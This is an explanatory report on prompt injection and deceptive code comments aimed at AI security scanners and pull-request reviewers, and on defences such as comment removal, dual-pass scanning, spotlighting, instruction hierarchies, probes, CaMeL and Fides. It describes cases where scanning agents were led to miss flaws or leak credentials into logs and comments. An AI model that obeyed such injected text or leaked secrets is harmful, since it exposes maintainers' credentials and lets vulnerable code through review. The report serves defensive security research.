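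No confirmed case is known in which a source code comment or text in a dependency led a scanning agent to disclose secrets to a real attacker. One likely reason is that attackers have found it easier to take environment variables with a malicious package's own code. Text becomes more useful to an attacker when the victim scans a package without installing it, because the agent may then be the only thing on the machine that acts on the package's contents.

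Such a theft could also go unnoticed. In Guan's first demonstration, the credentials appeared in both the job log and a comment. An attacker who used only the log would leave nothing in the pull request's conversation for a maintainer to see. If someone used the stolen key weeks later, its owner might have no reason to connect that with a scan.

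## What can cleaning the code before a scan prevent, and what can it not?

Cleaning can keep misleading text away from the model when the text is somewhere the cleaning software can locate, such as in a code comment. It can't reliably separate true statements about the code from false ones, because both can use the same words. Stricter cleaning removes more misleading text but also more information that a scanner could use.

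The general name for this cleaning is input sanitisation. Software removes, alters or filters parts of a copy of the code before the model reads it, leaving the project's own files unchanged.

### How a cleaner removes comments

A reliable cleaner uses a parser, the part of a compiler that distinguishes code, string values and comments. Just searching for comment symbols causes mistakes. In JavaScript, two slashes start a comment but also appear in web addresses, so a cleaner that deleted the rest of the line after every pair could hide real code from the scanner. It also helps to replace each comment with a blank line, so that line numbers in the scanner's report still match the original file.

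After this treatment, `find_user` looks like this:

```python
def find_user(db, name):

    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    cursor = db.cursor()
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

The claim that something upstream checks `name` is gone, and the SQL injection is as easy to find as before.

Docstrings are harder to remove than comments. Python's parser treats them as string values, so a cleaner that deletes only comments will keep them. Some programs also use their docstrings while running, for instance to print help text. In the experiment on 100 short programs, Thornton left both comments and docstrings out of the bare versions, which is more than an ordinary comment remover would do.

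Comments can also appear inside other text. A SQL query in a Python string may have its own comments, which Python parses as part of the string. Malware may contain a whole encoded program. According to the description Schneier quotes, the Hades file has an opening comment followed by a long list of character codes that the file decodes and runs. If a scanner decodes such a program and gives the result to a model, it has to clean the result too.

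A classifier is the easiest scanner to protect, because it receives only what the software puts in its prompt. A scanning agent may open the original file, read the commit history or look up documentation online. The operator has to clean what each of the agent's tools returns, or give the agent a cleaned copy of the project and no access to the original. The cleaned copy may not build correctly, because a few comments affect the build. In Go, for example, a comment at the top of a file can determine whether the compiler includes that file.

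### Which known attacks would comment removal have stopped?

Removing code comments would have deleted the text in some public cases and left it untouched in others:

| Case | Where the text was | Does removing code comments delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hades packages on PyPI | A block comment at the top of a JavaScript file | Yes |
| Scripts on Cloudflare Workers | Comments throughout the script | Yes |
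| eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 | A string value | No |
| Hidden notes in READMEs, issues and pull requests | HTML comments | Only if the cleaner also handles HTML |
| Comment and Control | Titles, descriptions and comments on GitHub | No |
| Azure/durabletask | A rule file for Cursor | No |
| GhostCommit | An image, and an AGENTS.md file that pointed to it | No |

In the Hades case, removing comments before the scan would have kept the entire comment from reaching the model, whether the attackers wanted a clean verdict or a refusal. The obfuscated program would have remained, and that alone might have made some models refuse.

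A more thorough cleaner could also delete strings the program never uses, such as the message in the npm package. But it would have to keep the strings the program does use, including any misleading ones.

If only the diff is cleaned for a pull request reviewer, injected instructions can remain in the title, description and earlier comments. They can also remain in package descriptions, file names and variable names. A scanner that doesn't need images can leave them out. An AGENTS.md file is harder to leave out, but a scanner can read the version that maintainers have already accepted.

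Deleting a comment can also destroy evidence. Koi's engine raised its alert because of the message to AI scanners, and in Cloudflare's test, 1,000 added notices made five of the seven models more likely to flag a script. A scanner should therefore search for such text before it removes anything, and record what it finds.

### The dispute over removing comments

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) recommends removing comments before analysis and calls this "trivial but highly effective", but reports no test of it. The paper's other results suggest how much it could achieve, since removing the added comments would return each script to its original condition. On average, the models did about as well with one or 20 added comments as with none, so removing them would have gained almost nothing. But for the one model whose detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, it would probably have restored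 most of the loss.

Removing comments would also make the verdict depend less on the language a programmer writes them in. One of Cloudflare's models flagged scripts at a rate 14 percentage points higher when the notices were in Russian. Such a model might also be more likely to flag code with honest Russian comments.

Thornton advises against removing comments, mainly because of one model's results. DeepSeek Chat detected 93% of flaws with the adversarial comments in place and 89% after a cleaner removed them. Removing the comments leaves the bare code, on which DeepSeek also scored 89%. With the comments, it detected five flaws that it had missed in the bare code and missed one that it had detected there, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.219).

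Thornton attributes this to weaker models losing helpful context. But the comments in this test were misleading, so removing them can't show what a scanner loses when accurate comments are removed.

The other three models in the defence test did not show a consistent loss:

| Model | With adversarial comments | After comment removal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.9% | 95.9% |
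| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 92.0% | 91.0% |

The first two rows are not evidence of gains, because the columns cover different sets of tests. The percentages in the right-hand column fit a total of 290 tests per model, which equals two misleading versions of all 100 programs plus three elaborate versions of the 30 easier ones. The easier programs therefore seem to count several times.

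Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 95 of the 100 bare programs, including all 30 of the easier ones. On this mixture, its score on bare code alone would be:

(95 + 95 + 3 × 30) / 290 = 280/290 ≈ 96.6%

Its actual score after comment removal was 96.9%, or one more detection. The same calculation gives DeepSeek Chat 91.4%, about two points above its actual score. If the cleaner removed everything, the model received the same programs as before, and the gap shows how much its answers vary between runs.

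Thornton's main experiment provides better evidence about honest comments. When accurate comments warned about the flaw, detection by the five commercial models ranged from 0.1 points lower to 3 points higher than on code without comments. Real comments rarely point out the flaw, so removing them from programs this short probably does little to reduce detection. The experiment doesn't cover large projects, where a comment may explain something the model would otherwise have to work out from several files.

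The evidence doesn't support either Cloudflare's claim that removing comments is "highly effective" or Thornton's unqualified advice against it. If an operator can run two scans, Thornton's dual-pass method avoids much of the dispute. The scanner reads the code once with comments and once without, and reports anything it finds in either pass. A deceptive comment then can't suppress a flaw that the model finds in the version without comments. If the model finds a flaw only in that version, a person can check whether a comment caused the difference.

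This method detected 96.1% of flaws on the same mixture of tests, compared with 93.2% for comment removal alone. It doubles the number of model calls and will probably raise more false alarms, which the test could not measure.

### Removing the text around a change

The clearest benefit from removal comes from a test on pull requests. Alexopoulos and colleagues also adapted the text of their 33 pull requests until the reviewer approved them, which worked in 32 cases. They then removed parts of that text and ran the reviewer again:

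| What the researchers removed | Not rejected by Claude Code | Not rejected by CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Description | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
| Description and commit message | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description and code comments | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| All three | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

With all three removed, the only changes that still got through were the four that the reviewers had also approved with a plain description. Removing them undid the whole effect of the misleading text but could not improve on the reviewers' ordinary performance.

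The partial results show why an operator has to consider every source of text. Emptying the description was enough for most of the changes that Claude Code reviewed, but not for most of those that CodeRabbit reviewed. The remaining code comments were enough to mislead CodeRabbit on one change, and the commit message was enough on another.

Alexopoulos and colleagues adapted the text to reviewers that read all of it. They did not test an attacker who knows that the reviewer ignores descriptions, commit messages and comments. Such an attacker could still put text in names, string values and documentation files.

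They also did not measure what honest contributors would lose without their descriptions. A reviewer can compare what a description says a change should do with what the code does, and one false claim backfired with Claude Code this way.

### Invisible characters and misleading names

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some invisible characters. An attacker can use them to write text that a person doesn't see but a model may still read. A cleaning step can delete these characters or replace them with visible codes. Replacement is safer in source code because string values may need the invisible characters. For example, Persian uses one to control how letters join, and many emoji use another.

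Removing invisible characters is easy, but it addresses a rare problem, since nearly all the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found in READMEs was in HTML comments. Anthropic's Claude Code action removes invisible characters, HTML comments, image descriptions and hidden HTML attributes from GitHub text, but Anthropic warns that new ways around this may emerge.

Removing hidden text keeps the model from reading anything a human reviewer couldn't see. It doesn't stop injections in visible text, such as the pull request title that Guan used to get credentials from Claude Code Security Review. It can also disrupt projects that use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents.

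Misleading names require a different treatment. Cloudflare suggests replacing the names of variables with neutral ones, so that a reassuring name can't influence the model. If a cleaner also did this for the function's own name, `find_user` would become:

```python
def function1(variable1, variable2):

    variable3 = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + variable2 + "'"
    variable4 = variable1.cursor()
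    variable4.execute(variable3)
    return variable4.fetchone()
```

The flaw is still recognisable because it depends on how the code builds the query. The cleaner has to keep the names `cursor` and `execute`, since they belong to the database library, and it can't change the text of the query without changing what the program does.

Other flaws are harder to recognise without descriptive names. Suppose a function called `delete_account` never checks whether the account belongs to the person making the request. A reviewer can tell from the name that a check should be there. If the function is called `function1` and works on `variable1`, the reviewer may not realise that anything is missing.

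Cloudflare reports no test of neutral names. Thornton cites Le and colleagues (2025), who found that misleading names significantly reduced models' performance on code. This is a reason to neutralise false names, but it also shows that models rely on names, so neutralising accurate ones would probably reduce performance too.

### Searching for suspicious phrases

A phrase filter looks for wording common in attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. When it finds a match, it can delete the text, warn the model or alert a person. Such a filter would easily find the message in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2.

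Thornton tested a version that left the comments in place and added a warning to the prompt when any of about 30 patterns matched. It caught none of the 57 vulnerabilities missed earlier, while comment removal caught 17 and the dual-pass method caught 20. Thornton concludes that comments had not caused these misses, so warning about comments could not help.

These counts are weak evidence about any of the methods. Thornton says the 57 misses came from the adversarial comments under the standard prompt, but the four models' scores in that test imply fewer than 30 misses. A second run would recover some misses by chance even without a defence, and there was no such run for comparison. If the comments didn't cause the misses, the result doesn't show whether the filter would work against comments that do.

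A longer list of phrases can still miss injections. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) discusses a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that used 3,963 phrases. The researchers who ran it warned that it could have missed disguised or non-English injections, and treated their count as a minimum. The notices in Cloudflare's scripts were in several languages, so an English list would have missed some of them.

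A phrase filter also has trouble with false claims that sound ordinary, such as "checked upstream", so phrase search is more useful for alerting people to crude injection attempts than for deciding what the model may read.

### Marking the code as untrusted

The software can also mark untrusted text as material to examine instead of removing it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues proposed several ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In the simplest, called delimiting, the software puts a special symbol before and after the untrusted text and tells the model in the prompt never to obey instructions between the two. In datamarking, the software inserts a special symbol throughout the text.

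Google later tried a version of this on emails, with a marker after every eight characters of the sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that usually trigger an injection. The model could still summarise the emails well, but was less likely to act on those phrases. Google's researchers expected the method to work poorly for attacks in some languages.

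The marks were originally meant to help a model recognise untrusted text. If they mostly work by damaging the attacker's wording instead, they may damage other wording too. A model can still summarise text with that damage, but a vulnerability may depend on a single character, and marks in the middle of names and operators could make it harder to find. Neither the original proposal's summarisation example nor Google's emails shows how well a scanner would read marked code.

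Developers have also trained models to make the distinction themselves. Thornton points to the instruction hierarchy, a 2024 method that trains models to put the operator's instructions ahead of any in the material. Another method, SecAlign, reduced the success rate of injections to about 0% in its developers' tests. Thornton suggests such training may be one reason the models resisted the adversarial comments.

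Both marking and training are defences against orders, not against false claims.

### Warning the model about comments

One of Thornton's prompts described all comments and docstrings as untrusted and instructed the model to rely only on the code. With the adversarial comments in place, the five commercial models had 14 induced misses under the standard prompt and 4 under this one. They had 10 under another prompt, which made them follow a fixed procedure for tracing data through the program.

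The fall in induced misses from 14 to four is encouraging. If the warning had no effect and the misses were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3% of the time. But the models read the same programs, so the misses weren't fully independent and the 3% figure overstates the evidence. Without the warning, the models also made 13 new detections. Thornton doesn't report how many they made with it, so it isn't clear whether the warning helped them find more flaws overall or just made them change their answers less often.

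Shahriar and colleagues tested two warnings against forged pull request information. For each model, they took vulnerable functions it had detected, added the misleading text, and counted how many it then missed. One warning was a general instruction to ignore such information. The other named the types of text involved and explained that the person submitting the code might have written them.

| Model | Missed with no warning | Missed with general warning | Missed with specific warning |
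|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 33.1% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini | 45.5% | 27.1% | 5.9% |
| Claude | 15.8% | 20.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral | 74.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek | 92.6% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen | 88.7% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| LLaMA 3 | 97.2% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| LLaMA 4 | 92.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |

The specific warning helped GPT and Gemini a great deal, but the five open models still missed 39% to 89% of the flaws they had previously found. Claude missed more with either warning than without one. A warning that helps one model may therefore not help another, and may even make it miss more flaws.

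The test used only vulnerable functions, so it can't show whether the warnings also caused more false alarms, as other wording changes did in the same study.

Liu and Gao's results suggest that researchers should test such prompts on functions that were not used to choose them. They tried several ways to make models check false notes from a static analysis tool. The approach that did best on their first set of functions rephrased each assurance as a claim for the model to verify. It raised detection from 64% to 82% on that set (adjusted p = 0.001), but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which was not a significant increase (p = 0.30).

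The winning warning was chosen and scored on the same functions, so luck helped it win. An operator who tries several warnings and keeps the best can make the same mistake, and should test the chosen one on code that wasn't used to choose it. Printing the line of source code that contradicted a false note didn't help either, because the models didn't use the contradiction unless prompted to check.

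### Removing claims that the code cannot confirm

A second model can check the comments before the scanner reads them. It decides whether the visible code confirms each comment, and the software deletes the comments that the code doesn't confirm. This is less destructive than removing every comment, because honest explanations of what the code plainly does remain.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that warnings in the prompt gave little lasting protection against adapted comments, while filtering out unverifiable comments before the scan gave the most consistent protection. They tested the filter only on fixed comments, not on comments adapted to it. The filter is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have written, so it could be misled too.

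Liu and Gao's study shows how well one model can check individual claims. They asked DeepSeek Chat to compare each of the tool's notes with the code:

| Type of note | Number | Rejected | Confirmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assurance that a check exists | 251 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| True assurance | 203 | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| False warning that a check is missing | 428 | 79% | 6% | 15% |
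| True warning | 488 | 45% | 31% | 24% |

The model separated true assurances from false ones well, but it was much worse with warnings and rejected almost half of the true ones. A filter that deleted every rejected note would therefore remove a lot of accurate information about missing protections. Filtering only the assurances would avoid that and still cover the claims an attacker is likely to make.

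Detection also depends on what the scanner is told about rejected notes. In development tests with false assurances, withholding the rejected notes raised detection by 6 points, while listing them separately as contradicted by the code raised it by 13. Liu and Gao then tested the second method once on 300 new pairs of functions. Detection by DeepSeek Chat rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), with no loss when the notes were true. Detection by qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance (p = 0.13).

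Deleting every assurance, true or false, did worse. It did not recover the detections lost to false assurances, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the assurances were true. The assurances were notes from an analysis tool about specific operations in C and C++ code, so ordinary comments may matter less. Still, this is more direct evidence than Thornton's that removing accurate text can cause misses.

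### Why no filter can be complete

Two projects could contain the same `find_user` function with the same comment, but only one of them checks `name` elsewhere in the program. A filter that reads only this function has to treat both comments the same way, so it will either keep the false one or delete the true one.

Reading more code helps a scanner check a comment only if the code contains the evidence. Thornton's published example of an adversarial comment states that a gateway, a separate system that receives requests before the program does, has already validated the input. Honest teams also use gateways for this. The gateway's settings may not be in the repository, so even an agent that reads every file may not be able to tell whether the comment is true.

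The filter must also either keep or delete claims it can neither confirm nor reject. Suppose a company's code has 10,000 reassuring comments, ten of them false, and the second model performs as DeepSeek Chat did on Liu and Gao's assurances. If the filter deletes only rejected claims, it removes about eight false comments and 200 true ones. If it also deletes the unclear claims, it removes nine false comments and about 1,000 true ones. At least one false comment is likely to remain either way, and nearly all the deleted comments are true.

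Real comments would probably be harder to judge than Liu and Gao's assurances, which concerned checks within a single function that the model could read to refute them. Claims about other files or outside systems would produce more unclear answers.

The filter may delete comments that the scanner needs to find a flaw. For example, a comment above `find_user` might read "callers must validate `name` first". A strict filter would delete it because it can't be confirmed from the function's own code. But a scanner could use the comment to look for callers that skip the validation.

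Cleaning also can't remove misleading features of the code itself. Enough harmless code can distract a model, as in the tests on large scripts and groups of pull requests. When a script is too long, Cloudflare recommends giving the model the functional code first and leaving out standard library code. This could help with ordinary long files, but many of the large scripts in Cloudflare's own test had malicious lines inside a bundle of library code, so a cleaner that skipped the whole bundle would also miss the malware.

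## What protects a project when misleading text reaches the model?

A project is safest when nothing important depends on the model recognising misleading text. The best current models resist most injected instructions, but attackers who keep trying can still get some through, and resisting instructions does little to protect against false claims. An operator can check the model's verdict with a method that ignores comments, and keep secrets where a scanning agent can't reach them. Many projects need both precautions, because taking away an agent's passwords stops it from leaking them but doesn't help it find vulnerabilities.

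### How models learn to rank instructions

In 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy that ranks the developer's instructions highest, followed by the user's and then by text from tools and other outside sources. To teach a model this ranking, the researchers planted instructions in low-ranked text and trained the model to answer as if those instructions weren't there.

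SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same injected text, teaching it to prefer the answer that does the operator's task over the one that obeys the injection.

The instruction hierarchy works only if the scanner's software gives each piece of text the right rank. Claude Code Security Review copied the pull request's title into its own prompt, which gave an outsider's text the same rank as the operator's instructions. Training a model to follow the hierarchy could therefore make it more likely to obey instructions in such a title.

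### How well current models resist

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, has detailed results for coding agents. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, trained an automated attacker on older Claude models to write injections for 40 coding scenarios. The attacker then made 200 attempts per scenario against newer Claude models. Gray Swan later built a stronger attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks.

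The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The last two columns show the results with probes added. Probes inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios with any success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
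| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

In the same scenarios, Claude Opus 5 resisted 97% of the earlier attacker's attempts but only 9% of the stronger one's. A low attack success rate therefore depends as much on the attacks as on the model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, but this does not show how that model would have done against a stronger attacker.

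Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because it practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Both points apply less to an open-source project that publishes its scanner settings, since an attacker could study the scanner without contacting the project.

Fable 5.1's results are hard to interpret because another model often answered in its place. Anthropic uses a classifier to detect requests that may involve hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger attacker's test, Opus 4.8 received about 64% of requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests and followed none of the injections. But the classifier didn't select those requests at random, so they may have contained easier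 attacks.

The same thing could happen during a security scan. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, but expects its classifiers to block some harmless work too. Operators should record which model answered, because it may not be the one they chose. Anthropic announced a newer version on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the table's figures describe its predecessor.

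Gray Swan also compared models from several companies, using 1,804 attacks from public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 overall and 0.3% of the time in coding scenarios. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The conditions weren't identical, since Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard classifiers and the others through their public services, which may or may not have extra safeguards.

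These scores also depend on the attacks used. The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, while Anthropic later reported 4.8%. Anthropic's figure covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and includes answers from fallback models.

In August, OpenAI published prompt-injection test results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of its current flagship. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model failed on about 0.05% of attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker sent directly through chat. It failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they reach a code scanner.

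All these tests measure how often a model follows an injected instruction, not how often a deceptive comment makes a scanner miss a vulnerability. A model with an excellent score may still treat `name` as checked upstream because of a false comment.

### What a low success rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is:

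P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance rises to 63% with 100 attempts and 87% with 200. If *p* is 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%.

The assumption that attempts are independent is often wrong. With probes on, 2.05% of the earlier attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in about 39 of the 40 scenarios (98%). The attacker succeeded in only 18, because some scenarios were easy to attack while all 200 attempts failed in the other 22.

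An operator can't tell from the average which group their project resembles. The formula is most useful as a warning against treating a 1% success rate as a 1% risk.

An attacker who makes one attempt against each of 10,000 projects, with a 0.1% average chance of success, should expect about ten successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. A worm that copies the same comment into many packages works on this scale, so a success rate that seems safe for one project can still produce victims.

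The same assumption appears in claims about layered defences. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their mistakes are unrelated. The same text may fool two language models, so adding a second model may help much less. Adding static analysis works better because it makes different mistakes from a model.

### Checking the verdict with static analysis

Thornton tested a defence in which static analysis tools examined the code before the model did. The scanner's software then gave the model each finding and its line number, with an instruction to verify whether the finding was real. Four commercial models detected 96.9% of the flaws this way, compared with 96.1% for the dual-pass method. Thornton reports that the static analysis findings recovered 27 of 57 earlier misses (47%), while the dual-pass method recovered 35%.

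The count of 57 misses is too high, because the main results imply only 27 for these four models. The defence scores fit a mixture of 290 tests per model, and on that mixture the phrase filter's scores imply 9 + 21 + 9 + 18 = 57 misses. Thornton may have mistakenly used the filter's own misses as the baseline, which would also explain why the filter recovered none of them.

A fairer comparison uses the same 290 tests throughout. Thornton's results for each type of comment make it possible to estimate how many flaws three of the models missed on this mixture without a defence:

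| Model | Misses with no defence | Misses with two passes | Misses with static analysis findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| Total | 51 | 32 | 26 |

On this estimate, giving the models static analysis findings cut misses by about half. Thornton's 47% is therefore a plausible measure of the improvement, though its baseline appears to be wrong.

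However, the test was very favourable to static analysis. Thornton had confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in the collection, so the tools could give the model a correct hint each time. In real projects, these tools miss many flaws. The keyword scoring may also have raised the results, because a model could get credit for repeating a hint such as "possible SQL injection" even while rejecting it.

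If the tools could find every flaw by themselves, the 3% that remained undetected were lost when the model made the final decision. An operator can avoid this loss by reporting static analysis findings separately, whatever the model concludes, but this produces more false alarms. SAST-Genius, a system that Thornton cites, uses a language model to filter static analysis findings and removes 91% of the false ones. But a deceptive comment could also cause such a filter to reject a real finding, so a person should at least review the serious findings that the model rejects.

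The hints should also contain only warnings. Telling the model that static analysis found nothing could act as a false assurance, and Liu and Gao found that false assurances from a tool lowered detection.

Static analysis is also vulnerable to comments. Many tools let programmers turn off a warning by adding a special comment next to the code, usually to deal with a false alarm. A stranger can add one as easily as a maintainer. Operators can usually configure the tool to ignore these comments, and should do so for outside changes and dependencies.

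### What a second pass adds

The dual-pass method removes deceptive comments from one pass, but it also gives the model two chances to notice each flaw. Thornton didn't test two passes over identical code, so it isn't clear how much of the drop from 51 misses to 32 came from removing the comments.

Neither method helps much with flaws that the model would miss anyway. One of Thornton's programs had a login check that leaked information through its running time, and four of the five commercial models missed it even when the code had no comments. Three missed a race condition, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. A better model or a human expert would help more with such flaws than any protection against comments.

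Scanning code once with comments and once without also does not prevent a leak, because the scanning agent can still follow an instruction it reads in the comments. An operator can reduce this risk by giving tools only to the pass without comments and running the other as a simple classifier.

### Treating an attempt as a warning

As with Koi's alert about the npm package, an injection attempt is a reason for a person to look at the package or pull request, even if the model's verdict is "benign".

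The software has to deliver alerts about suspected injections separately from the model's report, because a misled model can leave out a warning that was only added to its prompt. Anthropic's probes inspect text before the model acts on it, which is also a good point to record an alert. Such alerts help mainly against text that gives the scanner orders, since false claims about the code often look like honest comments.

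### Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

According to a summary by the security company Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance recommends designing agents so that a successful manipulation has limited consequences. For a scanner, this mostly means deciding in advance what the agent can read, run and send.

The surest precaution is to scan without credentials, since an agent can't leak a publishing token that isn't on the machine. The model key is harder to leave out because each call is billed through it, but the agent doesn't need to hold it. A small program called a proxy can receive the agent's requests, add the key and forward them to the model. OpenAI's GitHub action for Codex works this way. By default it also removes the agent's administrator rights, since an agent with those rights could read the key from the proxy's memory.

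A read-only token keeps a misled agent from changing the repository, but the agent can still read private code, so the operator should also limit the token to the repository under scan. GitHub recommends giving GITHUB_TOKEN read access by default and adding permissions only for the jobs that need them.

Blocking outbound network connections closes many routes for stolen data. The scanner usually needs an exception to reach the model's service, and each further exception requires care, as the Claude Code flaw involving Hugging Face showed. A network block also can't stop a secret from appearing in the scan's report.

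An agent that is forbidden to run commands when it scans strangers' changes cannot run an attacker's program. It also cannot test whether a suspected weakness is real, so its report may contain more false alarms. An operator who needs such tests can run them on a machine with no credentials or network access, and delete the machine afterwards.

Some tools use another model to approve commands. Claude Code's auto mode, now its default, combines Anthropic's probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test of browser agents across 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. The system card doesn't include the same test for coding. The AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack that got past this kind of AI approver, so automatic approval shouldn't be the only protection when untrusted code is scanned on a machine that holds secrets.

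### Approval before the scan and before publication

A maintainer can check an outside contributor's change before the scan starts. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code Security Review recommends using the tool only on trusted pull requests and requiring approval before workflows run for outside contributors.

According to GitHub's documentation, workflows that use `pull_request_target` run regardless of the approval setting. These workflows give secrets to jobs started by strangers, so they are the ones that most need approval. Maintainers can require it by storing the secrets in a GitHub environment with required reviewers. The job then waits, without the secrets, until a reviewer approves it.

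The reviewer has to look at the raw text of the pull request, including any hidden comments. Approval is also of little use for dependencies, because nobody can read thousands of lines of code before each nightly scan, and the scan is meant to make that reading unnecessary.

A person can also approve the report before the software publishes it. In Guan's demonstration with Claude, credentials appeared in a security finding, and a reviewer who recognised them would have stopped the leak. But an attacker may disguise a secret, and reviewers who approve dozens of harmless reports a day tend to stop reading closely. Limiting the report to a file, a line number and a type of flaw chosen from a list helps, because it leaves no field for an unexpected string of characters.

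In GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in a repository, the agent has read-only access and submits a structured request to post something. A separate job checks the request and carries it out with its own permissions. OpenAI's sample reviewer also leaves posting to a separate job. In both designs, the agent can propose a harmful comment but can't publish it directly.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the code

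Permissions apply to a whole job, but an agent sometimes needs to read a private file in one step and produce public output in another. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that controls how information moves between those steps.

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to scan a new dependency, identify which flaws matter given the project's private settings, and post the report as a public comment. The settings file contains a database password. A code comment in the dependency contains an instruction to include that password in the report.

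CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model receives only the maintainer's request and writes a short program. In simplified form, with invented function names, it might look like this:

```python
package = read_folder("dependency")
settings = read_file("settings")
findings = ask_reader("Which flaws affect this project?", package, settings)
post_public_comment(findings)
```

The reading model then examines the dependency and the settings. It has no tools and can only return an answer. The injected comment can't add a step that opens another file or contacts a website, because the program was complete before any model read the dependency.

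The comment can still influence `findings`, and the reading model might include the password in it. CaMeL guards against this with an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program one line at a time. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Since `findings` depends partly on `settings`, which only maintainers may read, the interpreter blocks `findings` from being posted publicly or requires a person's approval first. It does this without having to detect the password or classify the comment as malicious.

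The rule also blocks honest reports, because they depend on the settings too. The maintainer could ask for a private report instead, or leave out the settings and get a less specific public one.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email, banking and travel bookings. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and used two to three times as many tokens. The benchmark has no security scans, so the results for a scanner could be quite different. Scanning may be harder to plan in advance, because a reviewer often decides which file to open next after reading the last one.

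CaMeL does not protect the scan's verdict. If a deceptive comment causes the reading model to label an unsafe dependency as safe, the program still runs as designed and posts the false report. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude from CaMeL's scope attacks that change only the content of an answer, such as a misleading summary of an email, and a comment that makes the model miss a problem is an attack of this type.

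### Information-flow control: labelling what the agent has read

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft design that applies similar rules while the agent works, so the agent doesn't have to write a complete plan first. Fides gives every piece of text two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may see it.

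In the same scan, the dependency is untrusted and the settings are private. If the agent reads the dependency, everything it does next counts as influenced by untrusted text. If it also reads the settings, its later output counts as private. The software then blocks the public comment because the rules don't allow private information to be made public. It can also block commands that untrusted text may have influenced.

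With labels alone, an agent would lose most of its abilities as soon as it opened the dependency. Fides therefore keeps untrusted text in a variable that the main model can't read. The main model can send a separate model a narrow question about the variable, such as whether the package runs a script during installation, and restrict the answer to "yes" or "no". This prevents the answer from carrying an instruction, although it may still be false.

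Costa and colleagues found on AgentDojo that hiding text in this way let agents complete more kinds of tasks under strict rules than labels alone did. Under those rules, agents still cannot complete tasks that require them to act freely on untrusted text. Many of a scanner's questions can be answered briefly, but explaining a complicated flaw takes a longer answer, and an attacker can use the extra length too.

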